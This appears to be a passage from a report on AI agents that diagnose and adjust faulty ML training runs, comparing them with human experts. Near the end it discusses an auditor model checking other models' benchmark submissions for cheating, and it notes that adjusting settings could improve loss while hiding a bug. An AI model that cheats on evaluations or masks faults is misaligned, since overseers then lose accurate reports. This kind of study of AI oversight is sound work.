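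To test an agent, Zhang and colleagues set a constant learning rate of 0.005, 500 times the starting rate of that fixed schedule. At every step, OpenAI's o4-mini read a text summary of recent losses and learning rates and chose whether to double the rate, halve it or leave it alone. Nine halvings would bring it down to about the normal starting rate. The model lowered the rate and the run recovered, while an identical run without intervention continued to do badly.

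This diagnosis was easy because the learning rate was far too high and was the only setting the model could change. The expert had also started from a different learning rate, so the two tests don't show whether the expert or the model was better.

In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) gave a model more information. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4 reads the latest measurements, current settings, recent evaluations and its own earlier decisions. It can leave the run alone or change several settings, and it writes down what it expects each change to do. A smaller model puts the decision into a fixed format, and an ordinary program rejects any change outside preset limits. Training continues during this process.

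They tested this manager on three kinds of faulty run, with three random seeds each. In the first, a small language model trained on only 2,000 children's stories and memorized them. In the other two, a simulated robot arm trained to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, but bad settings made it reckless in one and too cautious in the other.

| Measure at the end of training | Bad settings | Bad settings with manager | Healthy run |
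|---|---|---|---|
| Story model, validation loss | 1.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Reckless arm, safe successes | 12.1% | 76.4% | 69.5% |
| Cautious arm, safe successes | 41.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% |

The manager used the same instructions for both robot runs but made different corrections, so it must have been responding to the measurements. With the story model, it intervened only 9 times in 57 requests. The healthy story run had ten times as many stories to learn from, which no change of settings could make up for.

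The manager can later check its diagnosis against the expectations it wrote down, much as Klein's fire commanders could check theirs. On the robot runs, 64 of 86 expectations came fully true and only one failed completely. In one extra run with the reckless arm, Rao and Advani hid the manager's earlier decisions from it. The manager then intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 before, and the arm succeeded safely only 65.6 percent of the time. The manager kept making corrections before the earlier ones had time to work. That is only one run, but a human reader who forgot what she had already changed would probably do the same.

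Rao and Advani acknowledge that ordinary early stopping could also have limited the damage to the story model. They didn't compare the manager with an experienced researcher or with a program designed for these particular faults. Their results show that a language model can correct some bad runs, but not that it corrects them as well as an expert would.

The planted faults resemble some real ones. Learning rates are sometimes too high, models can memorize small datasets, and Meta's OPT team lowered its learning rate when training diverged. But in these tests, the cause was present from the start and the agent had controls that could correct it. Changing the learning rate would not have fixed Marin's shuffling, the matching random seeds in SmolLM3 or the faulty addition function that OpenAI found. An agent that can only adjust settings might make such a fault harder to find by improving the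 loss while leaving the bug in place.

Live adjustments also complicate research. If a team compares two model designs and the agent lowers the learning rate in only one run, the team can no longer tell how much of the difference in results comes from the design. Zhang and colleagues record every intervention so that others can replay it, but this doesn't make the comparison fair.

### Why people might still need to read runs

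Agents may be worse than people at noticing that something unexpected has gone wrong, even if they are better at choosing experiments. TasteVal provides some evidence for a related weakness. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

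The experts were also more willing to stop an experiment partway. In the best attempts, they proposed about 49 experiments per run, usually with one change in each, and cancelled about five. Fable 5.1 proposed about 24, often with several training runs in each, and cancelled fewer than one on average, typically because of a bug.

Jaffe and Sherburn don't say how many transcripts they reviewed for this comparison, and the models got better results overall despite the weakness. The weakness may also be easy to fix, since a researcher could tell the agent to repeat the baseline with several seeds. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement.

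Measuring noise is also different from spotting an odd curve. In the closest test of noticing mistakes, by Sun and colleagues, newcomers to a project recognized the senior researcher's correction more often than the best language model did with the same record. Models' forecasts in Tea Leaves gave only weak warnings of failure, but that benchmark didn't test people on the same runs. Nobody seems to have planted unexpected faults in training runs and compared how often experts and agents noticed them.

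**Independent checking.** Another argument for keeping the skill is that a person who can't read a run can't check an agent's account of it. This would matter even if the agent were the better reader, because a weaker reader is still useful if she makes different mistakes. Let a be the share of faults that the agent misses, b the share that she misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

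ab + ρ · √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

Suppose the agent misses 20 percent of faults and the researcher checking its work misses 30 percent. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 6 percent of faults. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 15 percent, and her check adds much less. In either case, her check is worth having only if she doesn't raise too many false alarms.

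However, people can often check an agent's work without reading a curve. The hidden test scores in TasteVal show who did better, and Karpathy could confirm his agent's changes by training a larger model. A human reader is most useful when no such measurement exists or when the measurement may be wrong.

The person checking also needs the original record. The language model that audited automated research papers did little better than guessing until it could see the logs and code. The experiment supports giving the checker access to the record, but it doesn't show that the checker has to be a person. A laboratory could use a second agent instead.

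An agent checking another agent's work may make the same mistakes. To look for cheating in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor based on Opus 5.5, the model that got the best result. The auditor flagged none of Opus 5.5's final submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn checked every flagged submission by hand, but this couldn't catch cheating the auditor missed. Opus 5.5's submissions may well have been free of cheating, but the same finding from a different model or a person would be more reassuring.

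Researchers and language models could overlook the same faults, because models learn from what researchers write and may pick up the same rules of thumb. A model might have trusted PyTorch's faulty addition function for the same reason OpenAI's engineers did. If models and researchers do miss the same faults, having an expert check the agent's work would help less than it seems.

No study seems to have measured how often this happens with training runs. A laboratory could find out by giving the same 200 faulty runs to its researchers and its agents. At the miss rates above, both would miss about 12 of the faults if their mistakes were independent, and about 30 if the correlation between their mistakes were 0.5. To catch faults that both tend to miss, a team would need checks that don't rely on reading the curves, such as repeating a run with a new seed or on different hardware, or testing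 the model on fresh data.
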